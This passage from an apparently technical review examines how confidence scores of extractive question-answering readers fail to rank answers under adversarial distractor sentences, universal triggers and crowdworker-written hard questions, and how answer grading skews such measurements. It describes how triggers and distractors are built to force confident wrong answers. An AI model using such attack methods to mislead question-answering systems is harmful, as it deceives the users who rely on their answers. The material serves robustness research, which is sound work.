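
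Overlap with the original passage has the opposite effect. Of the questions that BiDAF still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The outcome depends on how well the question matches the distractor compared with the sentence that holds the answer. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote questions in their own words, whereas AddSent builds the distractor from the question's words, so the distractor is often the closer match.

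In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each question word contributed to the probability of a reader's answer on the original passage. Attacks that added a misleading sentence were 50% more likely to succeed when the sentence contained the nouns that had contributed most. This is relevant to premise 3 because the words that raised the reader's confidence in its original answer also made a distractor more effective.

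AddSent often changes the words that should determine which sentence answers the question. In 100 of BiDAF's failures, Jia and Liang found 75 distractors with a changed name, 17 with a changed number or date and 33 with an antonym (some had more than one kind of change). Ye and Durrett later found that how much a RoBERTa reader's answer depended on the proper nouns in the question was the most useful predictor of whether it was right on AddSent passages. The reader's behaviour therefore contained information about its errors that MaxProb did not fully capture.

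Training on distractors did not remove the weakness. Jia and Liang retrained a BiDAF reader on SQuAD with AddSent sentences added to the training passages, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then changed the list of fake answers and moved the distractor to the start of the passage. On this version, the retrained reader scored 39.2% and the original reader 34.3%. The retrained reader had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject fake answers from the first list, such as Jeff Dean.

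### From a wrong answer to a confident one

None of these experiments measured how confident the readers were in their wrong answers. But a reader chooses its answer span using the same scores that softmax turns into MaxProb. If shared words raise the distractor's score, they make an error more likely and also increase the reader's confidence in that error when it occurs.

In another of Jia and Liang's examples, the passage describes how two of Tesla's uncles raised money in January 1880 to help him leave Gospić for Prague. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the added sentence is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Suppose that on the original passage the model gives "Prague" a score of 6, "Gospić" a score of 4 and everything else a negligible score. (These scores are invented, with one per span for simplicity.) It answers "Prague" with a confidence of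 0.88. The added sentence contains "moved to" and "city", which closely match the question, so suppose "Chicago" scores 9. The model now answers "Chicago" with a confidence of 0.95. A system that withholds answers with confidence below 0.9 would therefore withhold the right answer on the original passage and show the wrong one on the altered passage.

A distractor can also shift only one end of the predicted span. Suppose the start probabilities are 0.55 for "Prague" and 0.45 for "Chicago", and the end probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The most probable span then runs from "Prague" to "Chicago", with a probability of only 0.44. Jia and Liang saw this happen with the weaker BiDAF system, which returned more than 29 words in 5.0% of its failures, longer than any reference answer in SQuAD's development set. Such errors do less harm to the ranking because their low confidence puts them near the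 bottom.

To see when the ranking becomes flat or inverted, let *m* be the distractor's score minus the right answer's score, and ignore all other spans. The reader is wrong when *m* is positive, and its confidence is

$$c_{\text{MaxProb}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-|m|)}$$

Confidence depends on the size of the margin but not on its sign, so it is high whether the right answer or the distractor wins by a lot. Suppose that *m* varies across questions with a normal distribution of mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Among answers with a margin of size *L*, the log odds of being right are

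$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = -\frac{2\mu L}{\sigma^2}$$

In this simple model, if the right answer usually scores higher, *μ* is negative and accuracy rises with confidence. If *μ* is zero, half of the answers are right at every level of confidence. If *μ* is positive, the most confident answers are the most likely to be wrong. The ranking reverses exactly when accuracy falls below 50%.

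Softmax confidence can still help rank answers under natural shift, where no misleading sentence has been added. The BERT reader of Kamath and colleagues got only 39% of unfamiliar questions right on average, yet its more confident answers to them were about twice as accurate as its less confident ones. On such text, a wrong answer may score only slightly above many other weak candidates, so its confidence is low. A distractor gives the reader one wrong answer that fits the question well, and that answer can outscore the others by a wide margin and receive high confidence.

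Raising the confidence threshold doesn't improve accuracy when confidence is unrelated to correctness, and it lowers accuracy when wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than correct ones. In the second case, reversing the ranking would help, but only if the operator knew that the passages contained misleading sentences. On ordinary passages, reversing it would put the answers most likely to be wrong first.

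### Two measurements of confidence on altered passages

Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, report low accuracy among the most confident answers. They compared a standard BERT-base reader, trained on SQuAD, with their own system, which matches each part of the question to a part of the passage. They ranked each system's answers on altered SQuAD passages by confidence, then plotted F1 for the most confident share of answers against the size of that share (coverage). For BERT, confidence was the sum of the start and end probabilities. They used only questions that contained a question word such as "who" or "when" and that a parser could analyse.

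They describe BERT's most confident answers as "very inaccurate". They suggest that BERT has overfitted to shared wording and is most confident when the distractor closely resembles the question, as in the Tesla example. But they call this only "one possible explanation", and the curve alone can't confirm it. A direct test would measure how much of the question each distractor repeats and check whether confident errors have the highest overlap.

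The curve appears to come from AddOneSent. Chen and Durrett report a gain for their own system that implies an F1 of 62.8% at full coverage, which matches its score on AddOneSent (it scores 50.5% on AddSent). AddOneSent adds a sentence chosen without querying any model, so if the curve does come from AddOneSent, the poor ranking isn't a result of searching for this model's errors.

BERT scored 52.6% F1 on the altered AddOneSent passages, compared with 87.8% on normal SQuAD. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, its most confident answers would also score about 52.6%, which could still be called "very inaccurate" next to the normal score. The remark that BERT is most confident on the distractors most similar to the question suggests that higher confidence goes with lower accuracy, at least among its most confident answers.

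Ye and Durrett instead found that F1 barely changed with confidence. They used MaxProb to rank a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa reader's answers on AddSent, excluding unaltered passages, and on two natural datasets. The first four numeric columns give the F1 scores, and the last is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Test data | Most confident 25% | Most confident 50% | Most confident 75% | All answers | Least confident 25% |
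|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered SQuAD | 72.4% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 68.0% | 61% |
| TriviaQA | 82.1% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 62.1% | 35% |
| HotpotQA | 79.7% | 75.9% | 72.2% | 66.3% | 49% |

The reader's overall F1 was similar on all three sets, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in ranking. Answering only the most confident quarter of questions raised F1 by 20.0 points on TriviaQA and 13.4 on HotpotQA, but by only 4.4 on altered SQuAD. MaxProb was also much worse at assigning low confidence to wrong answers on altered SQuAD, where the least confident quarter scored 61%, compared with 35% on TriviaQA.

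Accuracy on altered SQuAD rose even less with confidence than the simple model of margins predicts. RoBERTa's exact match on these passages was 62.1%, and at that accuracy the margin model predicts that 74% of the most confident quarter of answers would be exactly right. The F1 for that quarter was 72.4%, and exact match can't be higher than F1. Exact match was probably several points lower, since the gap between the two over all answers was about six points. Some distractors must therefore have outscored the correct answer by wider margins than a normal distribution would suggest.

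MaxProb still ranked answers poorly when the altered passages were mixed with ordinary ones. On an equal mixture of ordinary and altered SQuAD, its F1 averaged 85.0% over all coverage levels, about 5 points more than a random order, which would have scored about 80%, the F1 of the whole mixture. The gain was about 12 points when SQuAD was mixed with TriviaQA and 8 when it was mixed with HotpotQA. The model is less confident in many of its TriviaQA answers, which helps separate them from its SQuAD answers, whereas an altered SQuAD passage differs from a familiar one by only a sentence.

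### Why one study found a worse ranking than the other

The studies may disagree partly because they differ in how finely they measure accuracy among the most confident answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Only 3 of the 10 most confident are right, because in the other 7 the model scored a distractor far above the correct answer. Of the next 45, 36 are right, and of the last 45, 18 are right. The 10 most confident answers are therefore 30% accurate, compared with 57% overall. But if right answers are spread evenly within each group, the most confident quarter is 60% accurate, and AUROC is 0.61. A curve that starts at the most confident answers would show a severe inversion, while a table that starts at 25% coverage would show an almost flat ranking, slightly better than random.

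Ye and Durrett's figures contain a hint of this pattern. The average height of their curve on altered SQuAD, 70.9%, implies that F1 averaged about 71% at coverages below 25%, slightly lower than the 72.4% at 25%. The same calculation gives about 87% for TriviaQA and 82% for HotpotQA, both higher than the F1 at 25% coverage, as expected from a good ranking. But the calculation joins the known points with straight lines, so a difference of one or two percentage points is weak evidence.

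The readers also differed, with RoBERTa scoring 92.2% F1 on ordinary SQuAD and BERT scoring 87.8% on Chen and Durrett's selection of questions. In the simple model, a reader that resists more distractors has a more negative *μ* and a better ranking, so RoBERTa's ranking could be nearly flat on passages where BERT's is inverted. This is a guess, because neither study compares the two readers on the same questions with the same confidence score.

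The examples also differed. Ye and Durrett's set contains 2,560 altered passages, but Jia and Liang sampled only 1,000 SQuAD questions, so many questions must appear with several distractors. Scoring every version averages over the distractors, while Jia and Liang's AddSent score counts only the most damaging one. This probably helps explain why RoBERTa scored as high as 68.0%. Chen and Durrett used only questions that their parser could analyse, which may also have changed the mix of questions, in a direction that is hard to predict.

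Adding the start and end probabilities ranks almost certain answers in nearly the same order as multiplying them. If the two probabilities add up to 2 − *ε*, their product lies between 1 − *ε* and (1 − *ε*/2)². For a sum of 1.9, that is between 0.900 and 0.9025. The two scores can disagree more about less certain answers. For example, a span with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.31 has a higher sum than one with 0.64 and 0.64 (1.30 against 1.28) but a lower product (0.31 against 0.41). Adding therefore gives a better rank to spans with one doubtful end, including those that run from the true answer into the distractor.

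Varshney and colleagues trained a BERT-base reader on SQuAD and report an AURC for MaxProb (lower is better) of 6.71 on SQuAD, 46.73 on average across five unfamiliar datasets, and 33.69 on adversarial data. The lower AURC on adversarial data than on the unfamiliar datasets doesn't show that MaxProb ranks answers better there, because AURC also depends on accuracy. A reader that gets 66% of questions right would have an AURC of about 34 with its answers in random order, and so would a reader that gets only 30% right with its answers in the best possible order. They don't give the accuracy needed to tell these cases apart or name the adversarial reading sets, so we can't tell from the AURC whether MaxProb ranked the adversarial answers well, at random or in reverse.

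### Triggers and altered questions

A distractor can also work without repeating much of the question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for *triggers*, short strings of words that make a reader give the same wrong answer to many questions. They chose a target answer for each kind of question, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where", and looked for words to put around it. They then added the whole trigger, including the target answer, to the start of every passage with that kind of question.

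The search minimises the usual training loss, averaged over questions, with the target answer in place of the correct one. This raises the target's probability, which is the MaxProb confidence if the target becomes the top answer. As with AddAny, high confidence in these errors would be a result of the search method.

The triggers made BiDAF return the exact target on 31.6% of "why" questions and on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers worked on 96.0% of "why" questions and on every question of the other three kinds. Evidently, only the rest of the question had kept the triggers from working more often. Given just the word "where", BiDAF would return a place name if the surrounding words were suitable. Similarly, the model in Feng and colleagues' experiment stayed confident in "Stanford University"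 after "Broncos" was removed from the question.

The words around the target answer mattered more than the answer itself. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the same trigger raised its success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%. Some of the surrounding words often occur near answers in SQuAD, such as "because" before the answer to a "why" question, but strings made only of such words were much less effective. Reader models therefore use answer type and nearby words as cues, in addition to overlap with the question, and an attacker can supply these cues around a wrong answer.

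Wallace and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded, but not how well confidence ranked the answers. Chen and Durrett tested triggers on BERT and didn't measure ranking either. They report only F1, which fell by between 8.3 points on "where" questions and 16.8 on "why" questions. A fair test of MaxProb would build the triggers against one reader and rank the answers of another, so that the search has no access to the confidence being tested. Triggers do transfer to some extent, since those built against a single BiDAF reader succeeded on 4% to 50% of questions with three other readers, depending on the reader and the kind of question.

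A reader can also become more confident in an answer when the question is changed so that it no longer supports that answer. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for changes to a question's meaning that left the reader's answer the same but increased its probability. Because the search looks for increases in confidence, it can't show how common these increases are. AddSent also begins by changing the question's meaning, but it puts the result in the passage.

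### Questions written to beat a reader

For *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers wrote hard questions about unaltered passages while a SQuAD-trained model tried to answer them. The dataset, now known as AdversarialQA, contains only questions where the model's answer had an F1 of 40% or less against the worker's. Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions each against BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large.

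The rule for keeping questions makes these sets unsuitable for testing how well the reader that the workers were trying to beat ranks its answers, because that reader's exact match on them is 0.0%. Suppose a reader answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 900 right, then answers another 1,000 with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 500 right. Its ranking is good, but keeping only its mistakes leaves 100 answers at 0.9 and 500 at 0.5. The reader's confidence in these 600 answers has not changed, but AUROC is undefined because there are no right answers to compare them with.

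Retraining the same kind of reader with a different random seed only partly reduces the problem. The retrained readers reached an exact match of 11% to 20% on the questions written against their predecessors, so there were some right answers to rank. But they still shared many of the original's mistakes, so a poor ranking could reflect the way the questions were chosen. Running RoBERTa on the questions written against BiDAF would be a cleaner test. When trained on SQuAD alone, RoBERTa reached an exact match of 48.9% on them, which leaves plenty of right and wrong answers, and the questions were not chosen based on its mistakes.

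Confidence may behave differently on these questions than on AddSent passages. Workers were told to avoid words from the paragraph, and the longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 2.0 in the set written against RoBERTa, compared with 3.0 in SQuAD. Reducing the question's overlap with the right span should lower that span's score without necessarily giving any wrong span a high score, whereas AddSent increases the overlap with a wrong span. Confidence might then fall along with accuracy, as it often does under natural shift, and could rank answers better than it does with distractors. Bartolo and colleagues' results cover accuracy, so they don't test this prediction.

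## How much of the failure comes from the way answers are graded

Any measure of how well confidence ranks answers depends on a rule for deciding which answers are right, and much of the evidence on extractive readers uses exact match. If a reader gives an acceptable answer with high confidence and exact match marks it wrong, the answer counts as a confident error, and enough of these would make a good ranking look poor.

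### Right answers that exact match rejects

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian et al., 2022) gives examples from SQuAD. Exact match marks all six answers below as wrong, although the first four are acceptable.

| Question (shortened) | Reference | Answer | F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is Warsaw's flora so rich? | location | the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions | 0.14 | Yes |
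| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes |
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| How much will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| What else is typical of the weather in Southern California? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| How are NP and co-NP believed to be related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | No |

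If a model answered "Napoleon" with a probability of 0.95 and the reference answer was "Napoleon's", exact match would count this as one of the model's most confident errors. F1 doesn't reliably solve the problem. It also scores "Napoleon" as 0, because it treats "Napoleon" and "Napoleon's" as different words, yet it gives 0.84 to an answer about the wrong pair of complexity classes.

Bulian and colleagues took readers' answers that matched no reference exactly and asked raters whether each was at least as good as the reference. The raters accepted 55% of the pairs. The researchers also calculated three readers' accuracy on SQuAD's development set with these judgements included. BiDAF is the oldest and weakest of the three. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

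| Reader | Exact match | Accuracy by human judgement | Share of exact-match errors that were acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6% | 83.3% | 41% |
| XLNet | 88.6% | 96.7% | 71% |
| LUKE | 89.8% | 96.8% | 68% |

The stronger readers made few real mistakes, so most of their recorded errors were grading errors. This helps explain why studies seem to disagree about exact match. *PEDANTS* (2024) reports that exact match and F1 agree well with human judgments on two datasets with short answers, HotpotQA and an open version of Natural Questions, and less well on harder ones. For LUKE on SQuAD, exact match disagrees with human judgments on only about 7% of answers, but those make up two thirds of the answers it marks wrong. A ranking measure compares right answers with wrong ones, so it is sensitive to grading errors concentrated among the answers marked wrong.

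*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker agreement. Over 1,288 answers to questions from four datasets, human judgement correlated at 0.22 with exact match and 0.40 with F1, compared with 0.85 for the best of three language-model graders. But language models also wrote the answers, often adding words or units that the reference lacked, such as "93.5%" for "93.5". These figures probably overstate the problem for extractive models, which copy a span and so have fewer ways to depart from the reference.

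### Grading can be stricter on unfamiliar data

Exact match seems to reject a larger share of right answers on some datasets than on others. *NewsQA* (2016) reports that the same people scored 65.0% exact match on SQuAD and 46.5% on NewsQA. Some of the difference may be real mistakes, but people also disagree more about where an answer in a news article begins and ends. The SQuAD-trained reader of Kamath and colleagues scored 40.5% on NewsQA, far below its 81% on SQuAD but only six points below the human score.

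Scores also depend on the number of reference answers. When Bulian and colleagues graded the three readers against one reference per question instead of all of them, average F1 fell by about 7.5 points. A dataset with fewer references per question will therefore look harder than it is.

SQuAD's extra reference answers also make MaxProb look underconfident on SQuAD. For example, if annotators are evenly split between "gravity" and "under gravity", the training loss is lowest when the reader model gives each span a probability of 0.5, but a test that accepts both marks either one correct. Accepting only one answer removed this underconfidence but not the overconfidence on unfamiliar data, so the extra answers can't have caused the overconfidence.

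However, grading can still be stricter on one dataset than on another when each question has only one accepted answer, because that answer may be harder to match. People's exact match was 18.5 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD. With one accepted answer per question, accuracy at a MaxProb of 0.6 still differs by about 15 points between SQuAD and unfamiliar data. The two figures measure different things, but they leave open the possibility that much of the reader's apparent overconfidence on NewsQA comes from learning SQuAD's conventions about where answers end.

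Accepting several answers can also change the correct ranking of questions. Suppose one question has two acceptable spans with probabilities of 0.45 each, and another has a single plausible span with a probability of 0.7. If the probabilities are accurate, the reader is right 90% of the time on questions like the first and 70% on questions like the second, but MaxProb ranks the second higher. That order would be correct if only one answer to each question were accepted.

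### A hand check of confident errors

Kamath and colleagues read a sample of confident errors made by their calibrator, the second model they trained to predict whether the reader was right, not by MaxProb. They trained the calibrator on SQuAD and NewsQA, then tested it with either TriviaQA or HotpotQA as the unfamiliar data. In each case they took the 1,000 wrong answers with the highest confidence and sampled 100.

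Valid alternative answers and spans that differed slightly from the reference made up 62% of the sampled errors on TriviaQA and 34% on HotpotQA. The share could be lower for MaxProb, which ranks answers somewhat worse than the calibrator and so should place more real mistakes among its most confident answers.

For each dataset, they also sampled 100 answers that exact match had marked right but the calibrator had ranked low. For 25% of the TriviaQA answers, the passage did not contain enough evidence. For 65% of the HotpotQA answers, the right answer was the only plausible span in the passage, so the reader could have guessed it without combining the facts as the question required. Low confidence was reasonable for these answers, but under exact match they count against the ranking.

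By a rough calculation, grading could explain only part of the accuracy gap between SQuAD and the other two datasets. If misgrading were as common among all the reader's errors as among its confident ones, accuracy would rise from 48% to 80% on TriviaQA and from 45% to 64% on HotpotQA. These estimates are probably too high, because less confident errors are more likely to be real. Better grading would also raise accuracy on SQuAD, from 81% to between 89% and 94% if the reader's errors there resembled those of Bulian and colleagues' three readers. The gap between SQuAD and TriviaQA would then shrink from 33 points to between 8 and 14, and the gap between SQuAD and HotpotQA from 36 points to between 25 and 31.

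Grading could account for more than half of the gap on TriviaQA but less than a third on HotpotQA. This matters for ranking because MaxProb misorders answers pooled from two sources when equally confident answers are more accurate in one source than in the other.

### What grading errors do to a ranking

Grading errors that are unrelated to confidence make a ranking look flatter than it is. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that flip at random with probability *p*:

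$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1 - 2p) + p$$

It is exact only when half of the answers are right. It also assumes that right and wrong answers are equally likely to be mislabelled, whereas exact match mostly errs by rejecting right answers. Suppose instead that a share *q* of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and that their confidence is distributed like that of other right answers. Comparing one of them with an answer marked right is then a coin toss, so

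$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = (1 - q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{q}{2}$$

A true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.70 if *q* were 0.34 and as 0.61 if *q* were 0.62. Random grading errors can therefore make a useful ranking look almost random, but they can't bring the AUROC of a better-than-random ranking below 0.5. Grading errors could do that only if the wrongly rejected answers had higher confidence than the answers marked right.

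*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows that grading errors systematically bias AUROC when they correlate with confidence. In extractive question answering, this bias could make MaxProb look better or worse than it is. When a model splits its probability between several spans with different endpoints, its confidence is low. If exact match then wrongly rejects the chosen span, MaxProb looks better because a low-confidence answer has been marked incorrect. MaxProb looks worse when a model gives high probability to a span that follows SQuAD's boundary conventions, but the span is marked incorrect because another dataset's annotators drew the boundary elsewhere.

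### Results recomputed with better grading

Bulian and colleagues come closest to repeating a confidence result for an extractive reader under different grading. They used LUKE's probabilities to build a set of candidate answers for each question, choosing a probability threshold so that 90% of the sets would contain a right answer. The sets held 11.3 answers on average when only SQuAD's reference answers counted as right, and 4.3 when answers that raters had accepted also counted. Many high-probability spans were therefore right even though they matched no reference.

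This result comes from familiar data and doesn't measure how well confidence ranks answers to different questions. The test seems to have used unusually hard questions, because LUKE's top answer alone matches a reference for about 90% of the questions in SQuAD's development set.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared the AUROC of seven confidence measures under human and automated grading, but for language models that generate answers rather than extract them. They graded answers from four models by hand, about 100 for each pairing of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, the best measure for one Llama model had an AUROC of 0.92 under human grading and an average of 0.73 under the least accurate graders, which included exact match. The worst measure barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68, so poor grading hid most of the difference between the best and worst measures.

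Inaccurate grading can make a confidence ranking look better or worse than it is. For a smaller Llama model on TriviaQA, the AUROC of whole-answer probability, the measure most like MaxProb, was 0.88 under human grading, about 0.79 under the most accurate automated graders and 0.91 under the least accurate. Exact match is less accurate for full sentences than for spans, so the size of these differences doesn't carry over to extractive readers. But the differences went in both directions, which suggests we can't assume that better grading would improve MaxProb's results.

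Grading errors can be related to confidence in written answers partly because both can depend on answer length. The probability of a written answer is a product over all its words, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer, and some word-overlap graders also penalise long answers. Santilli and colleagues found that ranking answers by length alone did well under such graders but came last when language models did the grading. An extractive reader multiplies only two probabilities however long the span is, so this link should be weaker. The choice of grader also affects other results. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) reports a finding that lost significance in most settings under F1.

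### Why grading explains less when a distractor is present

Grading is a much weaker explanation for the poor rankings on altered SQuAD passages. Readers that fail on AddSent nearly always choose a span in the added sentence, and that span is very rarely the right answer in different words. The altered passages also keep SQuAD's original questions and reference answers, so grading should be about as strict as on ordinary SQuAD.

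Ye and Durrett's RoBERTa reader shows roughly how much grading could matter. Exact match marked 14.5% of its answers wrong on ordinary SQuAD. If 70% of those were acceptable, as with XLNet and LUKE, grading errors affected about 10% of all questions. On altered passages, exact match marked 38% of answers wrong. If grading errors still affected 10% of questions, they would make up about 27% of the recorded errors. By the formula above, a true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear as 0.72, which still indicates a useful ranking.

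Ye and Durrett also measured their coverage results in F1, which gives partial credit for small differences in span boundaries. By that measure, confidence separated good answers from bad ones much better on TriviaQA, where grading errors are common, than on altered SQuAD. If grading were the main reason confidence ranks answers poorly, the opposite would be more likely.

### What a clean test would need

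A clean test would keep a reader's answers and confidence scores fixed and change only the grading. Human raters would judge answers to familiar questions, unfamiliar questions and questions with distractors by the same rule, without seeing the confidence scores. The sample would need to cover the full range of confidence and include answers that exact match accepts, since some of those are guesses that the passage doesn't support. Comparing AUROC under human grading and exact match, within each source and for the mixture, would show how much of the apparent ranking error was due to grading. None of the studies above did this for an extractive reader under distribution shift.

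The sample would also need to be fairly large. With 100 answers, half of them right, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.10, which is as large as many of the differences at issue. With 1,000 answers, the margin is about 0.03.

Automated graders could extend the test to more answers. Bulian and colleagues trained a BERT model to judge whether two answers are equivalent. It agreed with raters on about 90% of the pairs that exact match rejects, compared with 76% for an F1 cut-off of 0.5. When language models do the grading, Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging the results from several of them. In their experiments, using four graders instead of one roughly halved the variation in measured performance.

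High agreement with people is not enough to validate a grader for this purpose. Ilia and Aziz found that graders with similar accuracy could still rank the seven confidence measures quite differently, because the ranking also depends on whether a grader's mistakes fall on confident or unconfident answers. Researchers would therefore need to compute AUROC on the same sample with both human and automated labels before relying on the automated ones.

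## Methods that reorder the answers, and how far they work

Rescaling MaxProb leaves the answers in the same order, so a better ranking needs information that MaxProb lacks. That information could come from the other candidate spans, the passage, repeated runs of the reader, or a check of how well the answer fits the question.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, work out what an ideal score would measure. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability density of input *x* among the inputs a model gets right, and $p_w(x)$ its density among those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses, ranking by the ratio of the two lets through the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers kept. Bayes' rule ties the ratio to *r*(*x*), the probability that the answer is right given the input:

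$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 - r(x)} \times \frac{1 - a}{a}$$

Overall accuracy *a* is the same for every input, so ranking by the ratio gives the same order as ranking by *r*(*x*). MaxProb gives this ideal order if it equals *r*(*x*) for every input, which is a much stronger condition than calibration. The methods below are all, in effect, attempts to estimate *r*(*x*) from more than one number.

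### A second model that predicts the reader's mistakes

To train their calibrator, Kamath and colleagues ran the SQuAD-trained reader on questions it had not trained on and marked each answer right or wrong by exact match. For each question, the calibrator received seven numbers: the five highest span probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer.

The calibrator is a random forest, which consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. One tree might split the questions by whether the passage exceeds 300 tokens, then split those with longer passages by whether the top probability exceeds 0.8. For a new question, the tree's estimate is the share of right answers among the training questions in the same group. The average of all the trees' estimates replaces MaxProb as the confidence.

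The training data were 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset. The table compares the calibrator with other methods on the test mixtures described earlier, whose unfamiliar half came from a third dataset. All the methods rank the same answers from the same reader, so their results differ only because they order those answers differently.

| Confidence score | AURC (lower is better) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
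|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, without passage length | 19.79 | 51.7% | 24.2% |
| The same, without any softmax probabilities | 26.41 | 24.6% | 0.1% |
| Mean probability over 30 dropout passes | 18.35 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Variance over 30 dropout passes | 28.13 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
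| Calibrator with dropout features | 17.31 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Outlier detector | 24.23 | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Best possible order | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 7.8 points, and removing passage length from its inputs reduced that gain by 4.3 points. Passage length reflects both the number of candidate answers and the likely source of the question. Removing the top probability reduced the gain by only 0.6 points, because the next four probabilities carry much of the same information. Those four also carry information that the top probability lacks. A top probability of 0.5 can occur with one other answer at 0.45 or with hundreds of answers at tiny probabilities, and MaxProb gives both cases the same score.

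Most of the gain came from answering more SQuAD questions. Based on Kamath and colleagues' figures for each source, the system with the calibrator answered about 76% of the SQuAD questions at the 80% setting, compared with 59% for MaxProb. The two systems answered nearly the same share of the unfamiliar questions (36% and 37%). With the calibrator, the SQuAD answers withheld were about 56% accurate and the unfamiliar answers given were about 60% accurate, so the reversal seen with MaxProb disappeared.

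Even so, the calibrator closed only 19% of the AURC gap between MaxProb and the best possible order. Part of that gap exists because the best possible order requires knowing which answers are right, but the calibrator's seven inputs also gave it little information. For example, they don't indicate whether the reader model linked distant expressions that refer to the same thing, sometimes as far back as the article's title. In a sample of correct TriviaQA answers that the calibrator ranked low, 45% required such links.

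### Giving the calibrator the text itself

Zhang and colleagues gave their calibrator a summary of the question and passage, made by averaging the 768-number vectors that the reader's last layer produces for each token. They also translated the passage into French or German and back, ran the paraphrase through the reader, and averaged those vectors too. The calibrator, a set of decision trees, took both averages along with 17 numbers like those Kamath and colleagues had used, including dropout statistics.

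On a mixture of SQuAD and Natural Questions, coverage at 80% accuracy was 53.4% with the 17 numbers alone and 60.7% with the vectors added. On the other four datasets, which neither calibrator had been trained on, coverage was 51.5% and 57.6%. Most of the improvement from adding the vectors therefore remained on other natural datasets.

Some of the gain may come from recognising which dataset a question belongs to. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the averaged vectors for SQuAD and HotpotQA, a straight line almost separated the two datasets, but right and wrong answers overlapped far more. Their best calibrator reached an AUROC of 0.703 on this mixture, only slightly above the roughly 0.69 estimated earlier for a source label alone. The calibrator may have done little more than sort questions by dataset, which helps only when the data mixes sources.

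Altered SQuAD passages are a harder test because they look so similar to ordinary ones. With the 17 numbers alone, even a calibrator trained on altered passages reached an AUROC of only 0.537 on them. Adding the vectors raised AUROC to 0.652 and coverage at 80% accuracy from 25.4% to 37.3%. When the calibrator was trained on the six ordinary datasets instead, the vectors raised AUROC only from 0.522 to 0.551 and coverage from 24.7% to 27.5%. The vectors contained information about whether a distractor had led the reader to a wrong answer, but the calibrator needed examples of distractors to learn to use it.

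### Averaging over dropout passes

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off once training is over. Kamath and colleagues left it on, ran the reader 30 times on each question with different units off, and averaged the probability of the original answer:

$$c_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{30} \sum_{i=1}^{30} p_i(\hat{y})$$

Here $p_i(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the reader's answer $\hat{y}$ in pass *i*. If a high probability depends on a few units, it drops in the passes that lack them, which lowers the average. This score covered 57.5% of the questions at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the calibrator, and needed no labelled examples. But it takes 30 times as much computation and requires access to the model's internals, which a company that sells answers through an API may not provide.

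The variance of the 30 probabilities did far worse, at 24.5%, probably because it ignores whether the probabilities are high or low. Suppose one answer's probability is 0.05 in half of the passes and 0.15 in the others, while another's is 0.7 in half and 0.9 in the others. The variances are 0.0025 and 0.01, so ranking by lowest variance puts the less probable answer first. Variance is still useful alongside other features, as the calibrator that received both the averaged probabilities and the variance reached 60.0%, the best result in the table.

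Averaging works best on errors that change from pass to pass. A distractor contains a cue that the whole network has learned, such as shared wording, so most of the 30 passes may assign high probability to the same wrong span, and the average would then be high too.

### Why rejecting unfamiliar questions does worse

An *outlier detector* estimates whether an input resembles the training data. Kamath and colleagues built one with the same random forest, features and training questions as their calibrator, but trained it to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. At 80% accuracy, ranking answers by this estimate gave 37.9% coverage, about ten points less than MaxProb.

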